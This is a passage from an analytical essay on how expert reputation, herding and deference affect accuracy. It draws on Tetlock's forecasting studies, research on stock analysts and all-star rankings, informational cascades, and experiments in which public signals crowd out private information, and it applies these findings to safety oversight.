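Forecasts, unlike peer review judgements, can be checked against what happens. Over many years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts and compared them with what happened. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), which he wrote with Dan Gardner for Cato Unbound, reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicts more of the same. Once a forecaster knew as much as an attentive newspaper reader, doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes added almost nothing to accuracy.

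The science journalist Sharon Begley reported in *Why pundits get things wrong* that the more attention the media gave an expert, the less accurate the expert was.

Tetlock's explanation distinguishes two styles of thinking. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea everywhere and are very sure of themselves, while "foxes" draw on many sources and often say "maybe". Foxes forecast better, but hedgehogs make better television guests. Hedgehogs also make most of the spectacular correct calls, as Tetlock explained in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, even though they are right less often overall. For example, an expert who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right. If people remember the correct predictions and forget the wrong ones, a hedgehog can earn a great reputation despite a poor record.

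This finding may not apply to every well-known authority. Television producers pick guests partly for their confidence, whereas a regulator or a testing laboratory may become well known because its work is good. Also, Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock as saying that experts in demand were more *overconfident* than obscure ones. Someone who says 95% when 70% would be right may still pick the right outcome as often as a more careful colleague. The harm comes when listeners take the 95% literally and stop preparing for the other outcome.

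Later research confirms that prestige is a poor way to rank experts, though it doesn't generally find that prestigious people do worse. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics and non-experts to forecast the results of 15 versions of an experiment on what makes people work harder. Citations and academic rank had no correlation with accuracy. The forecasters' effort, confidence and demonstrated ability on the task itself were better predictors. The average of the experts' forecasts beat 96% of the individual forecasts, so relying on the most eminent forecaster alone would probably have been less accurate than using the average.

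Tetlock's later work supports the same conclusion. In 2011 his team entered 2,400 volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The team won, partly by scoring the volunteers' accuracy and having the most accurate work together, which it could do without knowing which of them were eminent.

### What happens to a field when its star dies

A famous person's record can also look better than it is because few people try to challenge it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

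After a star's death, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Everyone else published about 8.6% more, and within five years this made up for the collaborators' decline. Most of the growth came from people who had previously done little or no work in the subfield. Their papers addressed its mainstream questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere, and unusually many became highly cited. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most cited 1% in all of biomedicine rose by about 38%.

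Few of the stars held positions that would have let them keep rivals out by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were unwilling to challenge a leading scientist. In support of this, they found that the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of one of the more heavily cited stars, and by a statistically insignificant 4% after the death of a less cited one. The two groups of subfields may differ in other ways, though, so this is only a correlation.

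The newcomers mostly added to the stars' work rather than overturning it, so the study isn't evidence that the stars were wrong. In Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, Graff Zivin said, "We are NOT saying that stars are bad for science." Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics or particle physics. But the study does undermine the assumption that capable critics have checked a famous expert's unchallenged work and found nothing wrong, since some of them may never have looked.

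### When agreement looks like accuracy

People who can't check an adviser's record often judge the adviser by whether the adviser agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied this by asking 46 people which of two boxes, shown for about a sixth of a second, contained more dots. Participants gave an answer, heard the answer of one of four recorded advisers, and could then change their mind. Half of them found out after every trial whether they had been right, and half never did.

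Even the people without feedback learned to prefer the more accurate advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that they treated agreement as a sign of accuracy, especially when they felt sure of their own answer. This is a sensible method if the two judgments are independent. If a judge is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

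Someone who is right 70% of the time will therefore agree with an 80% accurate adviser 62% of the time and with a 60% accurate adviser 54% of the time. Agreement understates both advisers' accuracy but ranks them correctly.

Judging an adviser by agreement fails when judge and adviser make the same mistakes, because each shared mistake looks like evidence that the adviser is reliable. In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made judges and advisers no longer independent, and people who received no feedback misplaced their trust in the ways the researchers had predicted.

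Reviewers who copy a leader also copy the leader's mistakes. Suppose the nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their leader is right only 60% of the time. If each reviewer copies the leader half the time, she will agree with the leader 77% of the time. An independent reviewer would agree with a leader who is right 80% of the time only 62% of the time. Anyone who ranked the two leaders by how often reviewers agreed with them would therefore choose the worse one. If this high agreement then persuades reviewers to copy three quarters of the time, agreement rises to about 89%, although the leader is still right only 60% of the time.

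A reviewer who remembers that she copied an authority's judgment can discount her own agreement. She has much more trouble discounting her colleagues' agreement, because she usually can't tell which of them looked at the evidence. Outsiders are in an even worse position and may count every follower as another confirmation.

Feedback stops people from overrating a famous leader, because they soon see if the leader is right only 60% of the time. Gardner and Tetlock point out that weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals anyone has studied, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Forecasters make explicit predictions and learn within days how those turned out. A safety authority that judges a rare disaster unlikely may wait decades for comparable feedback.

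### Reputation outside its own field

An accurate reputation can also mislead people who rely on it for a question it has little to do with. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that this is most dangerous when a new problem resembles the ones an expert knows. The expert recognises a familiar pattern and confidently applies the wrong model, and others go along because the expert's authority carries over to the new problem. Mars also argues that experts in this position do worse than novices, though this claim is theoretical and has no new data behind it. Tetlock's forecasters, by contrast, were about equally accurate inside and outside their specialties, mainly because they were not very accurate in either.

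A well-known example in AI is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said people should stop training them because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones.

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill discusses the reason in *Fool's Expertise* (The Observation Deck, 2026). Hinton knew a great deal about how quickly neural networks would learn to read images, but reading images is only part of what radiologists do. Faster or better readings give them more time for the rest of the job. So the forecast combined a claim about software, on which Hinton was an authority, with one about a medical profession outside his expertise.

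In a recent interview, the journalist Ezra Klein repeatedly asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, how he could disagree with AI pioneers like Hinton about the dangers of AI. Huang answered that Hinton had been wrong before. Cantrill, writing about the interview, thinks Huang should have said that Hinton's warnings go far beyond his expertise. A catastrophe usually involves a long chain of events, and understanding one link doesn't mean understanding the others. If the fear is that AI will help someone make a new pathogen, Cantrill would rather hear from people who synthesise viruses. He recommends a RAND report on extinction risk whose researchers consulted 11 experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology and deliberately left out AI experts.

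Cantrill's own argument provides most of a good reply to Huang. If expertise is confined to a field, an expert's mistakes in one field don't show much about their judgment in another. Hinton was wrong about radiologists because he didn't know what they did all day. That mistake is weak evidence against his view that advanced neural networks will be hard to control, a subject much closer to his own work.

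One miss is also a small sample. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 80% of the time, or mediocre, and right half the time. The next forecast then has a 65% chance of being right. After one miss, that chance falls to about 59%, and it should fall less if the next forecast is on a different subject.

The reply only partly excuses Hinton, because his radiology forecast was partly about speed. He expected a new technology to displace people faster than it did, and some warnings about AI depend on similar judgments about timing. The argument about fields also limits what his successes show. His work on neural networks is a reason to listen to him on what such systems might learn to do, but a much weaker reason to listen to him on whether a hospital, an army or a virus laboratory would fail to stop them.

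Cantrill's preferred experts have the same limitation. RAND's researchers left out AI experts to avoid predicting how AI would develop. Their report can therefore describe what abilities an AI system would need to cause extinction, but not how likely AI systems are to gain them. Answering the whole question takes both kinds of expert, and neither can vouch for the other's part.

### When reputation is earned

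Tetlock objects when people use his results to dismiss experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he said that using his book to justify ignoring expert opinion on the consequences of Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading." His experts barely beat chance, but according to jasoncollins.blog's *Expert Political judgment*, they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, too, the experts as a group forecast the size of the effects better than the non-experts, though they were no better at ranking the 15 treatments.

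Modest signs of achievement can also be informative. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes an exercise with 76 people who had knowledge relevant to Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Academic titles, employers and age made no clear difference to their performance, but those who had published at least one technical report or reviewed paper were better calibrated than those who had published nothing.

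These results fit together if reputation is a good way to tell experts from laypeople but a poor way to rank experts. A member of the public does well to trust a well-known engineer over a neighbour about whether a bridge is safe. An oversight board of engineers has a harder choice, because everyone it might listen to is already qualified. The most famous expert may be only slightly more likely to be right than the others, and the board can easily lose more by ignoring the other experts than it gains by following the most famous one.

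How much a reputation is worth also depends on how it was tested. Mars, whose paper is about the failures of experts, accepts that chess masters and experienced auditors are very good within their own fields. A chess master's reputation comes from thousands of games with clear results. The reputation of an all-star financial analyst, whose forecasts the market tests every quarter, should be worth something too. Alan Greenspan's standing as chairman of the Federal Reserve came largely from nearly two decades of managing interest rates and inflation. That record was a fair test of his skill at monetary policy but a much poorer test of his views on whether banks could be trusted to control their own risks.

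## Herding among financial analysts

Stock analysts provide about the best available test of whether experts copy one another and how fame affects the copying. A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage and forecasts the earnings per share of the companies she follows. Each forecast carries her name and a date, and within a year or so the company announces the real figure. *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?* (Cohn and Juergens, 2014) uses 1,428,647 such forecasts for US companies from a single database. Analysts' reputations are also on record, because every October the trade magazine *Institutional Investor* publishes a poll in which fund managers vote for the best analysts in each industry, with larger investors' votes counting for more. The top three in each industry become "all-stars".

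Herding means moving one's stated judgment toward that of others, whatever the motive. A remedy for herding with one motive may do nothing about herding with another.

### Why people move toward the crowd

An informational cascade can form among people who care only about being right. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, credit the economist Abhijit Banerjee with first pointing this out in 1992. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published a similar model in the same year.

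Suppose several inspectors judge in turn whether a boiler is safe, and it is initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each inspector takes a private reading that is right 70% of the time, then announces a verdict. She hears the earlier verdicts but doesn't see the readings behind them, and if the evidence is balanced, she follows her own reading.

1. The first inspector announces whatever her reading shows.
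2. The second can infer the first one's reading from her verdict. If her own reading matches, she agrees. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and she announces her own.
3. Suppose both said "safe", and the third inspector's reading says "dangerous". She knows of two readings for safe and one for dangerous, so the chance that the boiler is safe is 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063), or 70%. She says "safe".
4. The fourth inspector realises that the third would have said "safe" whatever her reading was, so the third verdict tells her nothing. She is in the same position as the third inspector and also says "safe", as does everyone after her.

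If the first two inspectors agree, later readings no longer affect the verdicts, even though nobody has made a mistake in reasoning. The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The line therefore settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time (9 in 58), however long it is. A majority vote on a hundred private readings would almost never be wrong.

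A cascade starts sooner when the leader is trusted. If everyone knows that the first inspector is right 80% of the time, a second inspector whose own reading disagrees should still think the first has a 63% chance of being right, and go along. The first verdict is then enough to start the cascade, and all the later inspectors are right exactly as often as the first, like the perfectly rational voters in Cato and Inoue's model.

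Cascades are also easy to break. Everyone in the line above can work out that it rests on only two readings. If someone publishes one more test result that points to danger, even one no more reliable than a private reading, the next inspector who gets a "dangerous" reading will report it.

Analysts can herd to protect their reputations even when they privately disagree with the consensus. In the model that Scharfstein and Stein published in 1990, employers can't observe ability directly, but they know that good forecasters tend to see the same truth while poor ones make unrelated errors. An analyst's mistake therefore looks like incompetence if she made it alone and bad luck if everyone made it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she has a 10% chance of losing her job if she is wrong alone, a 2% chance if she is wrong with the others, and no risk if she is right. If she thinks it 60% likely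 that she is right and the others are wrong, speaking up carries a 4% risk of dismissal (0.4 × 10%) and going along carries a 1.2% risk (0.6 × 2%). Dissent would be safer only if she were more than 83% sure of her view.

Plain conformity is a preference for matching other people, whether or not a career is at stake. In Solomon Asch's experiments, published in 1951, people who heard the rest of a group give an obviously wrong answer went along with it about 30% of the time. Weatherall and O'Connor also describe Charles Maitland, a physician who had overseen an early form of smallpox inoculation in Turkey in the 1700s. He knew that it worked, but back in England he was reluctant to perform it in front of his colleagues. He may also have feared for his reputation, and real cases often mix the two motives. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, scientists shared their data but also gained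 something by acting like their neighbours. This preference generally made the community worse at finding the better option, and it could leave false beliefs permanently in place.

Shared information helps to distinguish these motives. If two experts have read the same reports, one learns little from the other's verdict, so she has less reason to copy it for its information. But she looks worse if she alone is wrong, so her reputational motive to copy grows. Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, builds this prediction into a model and finds that stock analysts' behaviour is broadly consistent with it.

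### What happens to analysts who stand apart

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, tested whether analysts are penalized for departing from the consensus, as theories of reputational herding assume. They linked analysts' forecasts to whether the analysts later lost their jobs, and compared newcomers with veterans because employers have less evidence for judging newcomers. Brokerages were more likely to dismiss newcomers than veterans for inaccurate forecasts, and also for bold forecasts (those far from the consensus), even when the bold forecasts were no less accurate. Newcomers also stayed closer to the consensus and issued their forecasts later.

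This is good evidence that a young analyst takes a risk by departing from the consensus. It doesn't show that brokerages punish boldness itself, because a manager may see faults in an analyst's reasoning that don't show up in her accuracy record. Brokerages also don't reward accuracy alone. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage, and among equally accurate analysts, so were the more optimistic ones. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts who covered companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell.

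If newcomers keep unusual views to themselves, the unusual views that people do publish should be better than average. Clement and Tse (2005) found evidence of this in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*. They called a revised forecast bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the current consensus, or below both. If an analyst had forecast $1.00 and the consensus was $1.10, a revision to $1.20 or $0.95 would be bold, and a revision to $1.05 would count as herding. Bold forecasts were more accurate. After a herding revision, the remaining error was more closely tied to the revision than after a bold one, a sign that analysts had left out part of what they privately knew. Boldness was more common among analysts who had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for large brokerages.

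So a lone dissenter deserves more attention than a single opinion usually gets, at least where dissent is risky. This doesn't mean everyone should dissent more. The bold forecasts were accurate partly because analysts with little to add had not dissented.

Investors seem to know this. Emory Business reports on a study by Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim, who tracked 71,555 changes in analysts' recommendations (from "hold" to "buy", for example) on 5,714 firms between 1993 and 2005. They compared each share's movement that day with the movement of the whole market:

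| Change in recommendation | Toward the consensus | Away from the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | +1.75% | +2.15% |
| Downgrade | −2.4% | −4.0% |

The price didn't later reverse, as it would have if herding had misled investors. Jegadeesh and Kim conclude that investors allow for herding, and that it probably doesn't destabilise prices. This is an objection to the idea that herding among experts must mislead those who rely on them, because people who know that experts herd can discount their agreement. But these investors had years of prices from which to learn how much to discount it, and they could see the consensus on the day.

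Jegadeesh and Kim also found that analysts at large, reputable brokerages herded more, and that herding was lower after a 2002 settlement in which ten big brokerages agreed to separate their research from their investment banking. Some of the herding before 2002 may therefore have come from a wish to please banking clients rather than from admiration.

### How much analysts copy, and how much they merely share

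*Experts' earning forecasts* (Guedj and Bouchaud, 2018) compared forecasts with results for some 2,800 companies in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan from 1987 to 2004. The average forecast's error was three to ten times as large as the differences among analysts' forecasts. A year ahead, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that this year's earnings would repeat last year's.

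If the average forecast misses by three times the spread among analysts, the correlation between two analysts' errors is about 0.9. The formula for correlated reviewers in the section on following one authority then gives the eleven analysts who typically follow a US company the weight of about 1.1 independent ones. If the average forecast misses by ten times the spread, the eleven are equivalent to barely more than one. Their agreement was somewhat informative, since they missed by more where they disagreed more (a correlation of 0.46), but they were wrong on average even where they agreed perfectly.

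Guedj and Bouchaud think that only copying can explain why analysts' forecasts are closer to each other than to the actual results. They argue that if the evidence was too ambiguous to allow a good forecast, competent analysts should have disagreed with each other about as much as they missed. That would be true if each analyst had separate evidence, but most of them read the same company reports. A factory fire in November would also add the same error to every forecast made in June, even if nobody copied. The gap shows that analysts' errors are correlated, but not that herding is the cause.

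To measure the copying, Cohn and Juergens assembled 247,032 sets of three forecasts for the same company. In each set, one analyst makes a forecast, a second makes a different one, and the first then revises. If Ann forecasts $1.00, Bea forecasts $1.10 and Ann moves to $1.03, Ann has closed 30% of the gap. She may have followed Bea, or both may have reacted to news that came out after Ann's original forecast.

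To separate influence from shared news, Cohn and Juergens used the time between Ann's original forecast and Bea's, since less news can arrive in a shorter interval. They plotted the share of the gap that analysts closed against this interval and extended the line back to zero days, where any remaining movement should be due to Bea's influence. When Bea's forecast was one cent above Ann's, it led Ann to raise hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents, depending on how they handled cases where Bea forecast again before Ann responded. This influence accounted for 75% to 83% of the average movement toward other analysts' forecasts. Shared news would have taken 45 to 70 days to bring two forecasts together as strongly. The method fails if news tends to cluster between forecasts made close together, but there is no obvious reason why it should.

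All-stars and analysts at prestigious brokerages influenced their colleagues more than other analysts did. Influence was strongest between 1992 and 2000, when analysts could see each other's forecasts almost immediately and companies could still give favoured analysts private information. It fell after a US regulation ended these private briefings in late 2000. This looks like sensible learning, since analysts followed their colleagues most when those colleagues were most likely to have useful information.

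Cohn and Juergens found no sign of career-driven herding. Colleagues' forecasts swayed newcomers and veterans about equally. Analysts who were easily swayed were no more or less likely to become all-stars, join a better brokerage or leave the profession. Those who swayed others were more likely to become all-stars or join a better brokerage, and less likely to leave the profession.

This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding that newcomers stay closer to the consensus. Both could be true if young analysts avoid risk without following any particular colleague, for instance by staying near the figures the company itself suggests. Cohn and Juergens also separated newcomers from veterans with a two-year cutoff, which may be too crude to detect the difference. The evidence that employers punish lone mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that this punishment makes analysts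 copy one another.

There is even evidence that analysts exaggerate how much they disagree with the consensus. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) reasoned that an honest forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and an analyst says $1.10. Actual earnings will come in above $1.10 more than half the time if she has shaded her view toward the crowd, and below it more than half the time if she has overstated her disagreement. Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts tend to overstate their disagreement. Cohn and Juergens summarise this as putting too much weight on their own information and too little on other people's forecasts.

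An analyst can move toward a colleague's forecast and still not move far enough. Suppose Bea's forecast is ten cents higher than Ann's, and Ann should raise hers by five cents in response. If Ann raises it by only three, Bea has influenced her, but she has still given her own view too much weight. If Bernhardt and colleagues are right, copying can't be the main reason analysts miss together, because their forecasts differ more than their honest opinions do and still miss in the same direction. Most of the shared error must then come from shared information and from surprises that nobody foresaw.

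Analysts seem to exaggerate less when the news is bad. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts overweight their own information on average, but do so less, and may even underweight it, when their forecast is less favourable than the consensus. Jegadeesh and Kim likewise found that analysts were more reluctant to stand out when their view was negative. This may be the most worrying pattern in the literature for safety, since a warning is by definition less favourable than the consensus.

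### What an all-star title changes

Famous analysts may have more influence because they are better. To separate reputation from skill, *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?* (Jung, Lu and Wu, 2019) compares analysts who finished third in the *Institutional Investor* poll, and so became all-stars, with those who finished fourth and did not. It uses the votes from 849 yearly industry rankings from 2001 to 2014. Third- and fourth-placed analysts typically scored around 12 and 10, and the closest pairs differed by a fraction of a point. In the year before the poll, the forecasts of closely matched pairs did not differ significantly. Since nobody knew the scores in advance, it was nearly a matter of luck which analyst in such a pair became an all-star.

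After becoming all-stars, analysts made forecasts that were 18 to 24 points bolder on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the analyst furthest from the consensus on a given company. Their forecasts were also more optimistic, by up to 17 cents a share.

Investors also responded to the title. When a third-placed analyst changed a forecast by an amount equal to 1% of the share price, the price moved by an extra 0.25% to 0.48% over the surrounding week, compared with about 0.02% for a fourth-placed analyst. Third- and fourth-placed analysts had been almost equally popular with the voters, so such a wide gap is hard to attribute to ability.

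The evidence that all-stars became less accurate is much weaker. It appears only when Jung and colleagues restrict the comparison to close votes, where the new all-stars' forecasts missed by 10 to 12 cents a share more than those of the runners-up, mostly at a low level of statistical significance. The full sample showed no significant difference. The abstract of the version published in *Management Science*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?*, reports the optimism and the stronger market reactions but mentions neither boldness nor lower accuracy. The safest conclusion is that an all-star title makes analysts more influential and more optimistic without making them more accurate.

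An award can move stock prices even if the winning analyst does nothing new. *The Shine of Star*, by Chen and Lu, examines a different award and the stocks that analysts had recommended before the ceremony. Right after it, investors reacted positively to the winners' existing picks and negatively to those of finalists who had just missed out, although the recommendations had not changed.

Researchers disagree about how well the all-star title tracks skill. Stickel (1992) found that all-stars were more accurate than other analysts. Emery and Li (2009), in *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?*, found that recognition mattered more than performance in deciding who won between 1993 and 2005. In the following year, new *Institutional Investor* stars did no better than other analysts, and the recommendations of analysts whom *The Wall Street Journal* had named as stars did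 significantly worse. The voters may not mind, since investors usually put forecast accuracy and stock picking near the bottom of the qualities they value in an analyst and responsiveness near the top, as Fang and Yasuda note in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?* The rest of the market then treats a title awarded partly for responsiveness as a sign of good judgment.

Analysts may also find it easier to keep star status than to earn it. Klement's *Stars are treated differently* summarises research by Gil Aharoni and colleagues, according to which voters punish ordinary analysts for blunders but tend to overlook those of existing stars.

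Fame can also make analysts more independent. Yan compared award-winning analysts with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award, and found that winning made analysts less likely to herd. A secure reputation protects them if they are the only ones who turn out to be wrong. This fits Jung and colleagues' finding about boldness, though Jegadeesh and Kim had found that all-stars herd as much as other analysts. UNSW BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts' earnings forecasts* reports that analysts who rely less on a company's own guidance forecast its reported earnings less accurately, partly because managers can steer reported earnings toward their targets. When reputable analysts rely less on guidance, though, their forecasts give investors more new information. Some of the all-stars' lost accuracy, if it is real, might therefore come from thinking for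 themselves.

A celebrated analyst is freer to break with the crowd, and her colleagues are more inclined to follow her. This helps the group when she has spotted something the others missed, but it also spreads her mistakes.

### How much carries over to safety

The findings about reputation probably apply best to safety authorities. Investors gave heavy weight to a near-random title even though they could look up the analyst's record, and people who rely on a safety authority have much less to look up. If they start with no opinion about whether an authority is right 80% or 60% of the time, and the true figure is 60%, they need about 30 clear outcomes, on average, to be 95% sure of it. An analyst who follows ten companies produces that many in three years, but an authority whose judgments get one clear test a year takes three decades. An undeserved reputation should therefore last longer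 in safety than among analysts.

Bernhardt and colleagues' finding is less likely to carry over to inspectors. Analysts have a reason to exaggerate their differences, because a striking forecast attracts clients and trading commissions. Inspectors earn no commission for unusual opinions. Everyone can see the delay caused by a false alarm, but a missed hazard may stay hidden until long after the inspector has changed jobs. Inspectors' incentives look more like those of the newcomers in Hong and colleagues' study, and more lopsided. This is an inference from incentives, and nobody has measured herding in inspectors the way economists have measured it in analysts.

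Investors can protect themselves against herding by discounting agreement among analysts and paying more attention to dissent. In principle, readers of safety verdicts can do the same, but they need to know who spoke first and who had read whose views. Investors can get that information from share prices and dated forecasts, but a joint statement signed by ten institutions usually doesn't provide it.

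Cohn and Juergens's method could help safety oversight bodies because it doesn't require the actual earnings, only a series of dated estimates from people who can see each other's work. An oversight body that asked its reviewers to record an initial numerical estimate of risk and date every later change could measure how much each reviewer's estimate influences the others. It could then find out, without waiting for an accident, whether one person was setting everyone's estimate.

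## Whether people check less once a trusted source has spoken

The second premise is that people who defer to a trusted source do less checking of their own. A change of opinion doesn't show this, since an analyst who moves her forecast toward a famous colleague's may have studied the company as hard as ever. Effort is harder to observe than opinion because people don't report what they left unchecked. Economists measure it in the laboratory by charging people for information and counting how much they buy.

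### How free information can leave a market knowing less

Central banks have become much more open about their plans for interest rates, partly to help markets predict rates. *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information in Financial Markets* (Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, 2011) shows how this openness can make those predictions worse.

In their model, traders deal in an asset whose payout depends on the interest rate the bank will set. Everyone receives an informative but imperfect public signal from the bank, and a trader can also pay for a private signal. Everyone learns something from the market price too, because traders who have bought information push the price toward the truth. Random changes in the supply of the asset blur the price, so it never reveals everything.

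A trader buys a private signal only if it adds enough to what she can learn for free from the bank and the price. When some traders buy and others don't, both groups must be equally well off, which happens at only one level of free information. If the bank's signal becomes more precise, free information rises above that level and some traders stop buying. The price then reflects less private knowledge, and traders keep dropping out until it has lost as much information as the bank added.

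Measuring information by its precision (one divided by the variance of the error), the condition is

precision of public information + precision of the price = s / (e^(2c/r) − 1)

where s is the precision of the private signal, c is its cost and r is the traders' tolerance for risk. The bank controls nothing on the right-hand side. Traders who don't buy therefore end up knowing as much as before, and since there are now more of them, the average trader knows less.

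The effect can be large. In *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information*, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz (2011) illustrate the model with example values, under which raising the precision of public information from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts the share of traders who buy private information from 97% to 38%. Average information per trader falls from 1.26 to 0.96, and the variance of the market's prediction error rises by about a quarter.

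Once no trader is buying information of their own, a more precise public signal can only help, because there is no private checking left to lose. The harm therefore occurs at intermediate levels of precision, where Kool and colleagues conclude that a central bank should disclose less than it knows. It can occur even if the bank is better informed than any single trader, provided that traders are nearly indifferent to risk. The traders in this model know exactly how reliable the bank is, and they check less because checking has become worth less to them, not because they are in awe of the bank.

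### The market in the laboratory

Middeldorp and Rosenkranz recreated this market with students at Utrecht University. In each of six sessions, 16 to 20 people traded for 25 rounds, the first five of which did not count. The asset paid 200 units on average, with a standard deviation of 70. Everyone received a free public signal, whose standard deviation varied by round from 1 (almost perfect) to 90 (poor). A trader could also buy a private signal with a standard deviation of 40 for 120 units, about 1% of the expected value of the trader's assets.

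| Standard deviation of the free signal | Traders who bought their own signal (median) | Average error of public information alone | Average error of the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 69% | 44.1 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 53% | 22.0 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 19% | 7.9 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 20% | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.8 | 9.7 |

Better public information made people check much less, but it mostly made the market more accurate. The exception was when the free signal's standard deviation fell from 30 to 10. The share of buyers dropped most sharply at that step, and the price error rose from 15.7 to 19.1.

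The evidence for that rise is fairly weak. The rise is not statistically significant across all six sessions. It becomes significant without the first session, but that was the only session in which errors did not rise, so leaving it out favours the result. In the three sessions with more experienced traders, the rise is significant for one measure of the price but not for another.

The last three rows of the table also support deference. When the free signal was good, a trader who repeated it would have been closer to the truth than the market price was, partly because the random supply distorted the price.

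Real central banks haven't clearly done this kind of damage either. In Middeldorp and Rosenkranz's review, studies of actual interest-rate markets together suggest that greater openness has made policy easier to predict. The studies compare periods before and after reforms, so they can't rule out harm from even greater openness.

Some field evidence of reduced checking comes from financial markets. In the mid-1990s the US Securities and Exchange Commission began putting company filings online in stages through a system called EDGAR. Bird, Karolyi and colleagues (2021) reasoned in *More is Less* that investors with free access to what managers already knew would do less digging for what managers did not know. Share prices would then be less useful to managers deciding how much to invest. After a company's filings went online, its investment became 36.9% less sensitive to its market valuation.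 The staged introduction makes a coincidence less likely, but the measure is indirect because nobody observed the investors' research.

### Checking less, or trusting too much

Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020), in *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, separated checking less from giving a public signal too much weight. Their traders, usually 15 to a market, traded an asset that would pay either 0 or 10. They could buy as many private signals as they could afford, each right 80% of the time. In some markets they also received a free public signal that was right either 80% or 70% of the time.

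The free signal reduced buying, as in Utrecht. In 79 of the 80 markets, the traders' combined signals would have been enough to identify the payout, but prices failed to reflect this. Near the end of trading, prices were almost 90% accurate without a free signal, about 80% with the weaker public signal and about 70% with the stronger one.

A further version of the experiment shows why. Everyone again received the same free signal, right 80% of the time, but nobody knew that the others had received it too. These traders bought even fewer private signals than those with the equally accurate public signal, but their prices were about as accurate as with no free signal. So in this experiment reduced checking did little harm on its own. The harm came from traders knowing that everyone else had heard the same announcement, which gave them a reason to price the asset according to what others would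 believe.

The traders' combined private signals remained reliable partly because each signal was so accurate. Ruiz-Buforn, Alfarano and colleagues (2018) also ran markets where private signals were right only 60% of the time, in an earlier version of the study titled *Crowding out effect and traders' overreliance on public information in financial markets*. In only a few of those markets did the traders' combined signals identify the payout. The study also found that a public signal barely changed how many people bought information, but buyers bought fewer pieces of it, so counting how many people were checking would have missed the decline.

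Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, had already explained why people might give a public signal too much weight. In their model, each person has some private evidence and hears a public signal. She wants to be right, but she also gains from being close to what others say. The public signal helps with both aims, since it is evidence about the truth and also a good guide to everyone else's answer. The weight she gives it is

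α / (α + (1 − r)β)

where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of her private evidence, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about matching others. If the two sources are equally precise, the most accurate weight is one half. With r at three quarters, she gives the public signal a weight of 80%. Morris and Shin call public information a "double-edged instrument", because people's overreaction to it magnifies any error it contains.

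In a comment on their paper, Svensson (2005) argued that the harmful case is very unusual. A more precise public signal makes people less accurate only if they care more about matching others than about being right and the signal is less than one eighth as precise as a single person's private evidence. Central banks spend far more on analysing the economy than any one trader, so their information is very unlikely to be that imprecise.

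Morris, Shin and Tong accepted this in their reply, but pointed out that the threshold is higher when the choice is between a public signal and none. The signal then does harm whenever it is less than 2r − 1 times as precise as private evidence. If r is three quarters, the threshold is half the precision of private evidence, and it approaches equal precision as the wish to agree grows stronger. They also noted that a central bank looks to the market for guidance, and the more the bank has shaped the market's beliefs, the more that guidance reflects the bank's own views.

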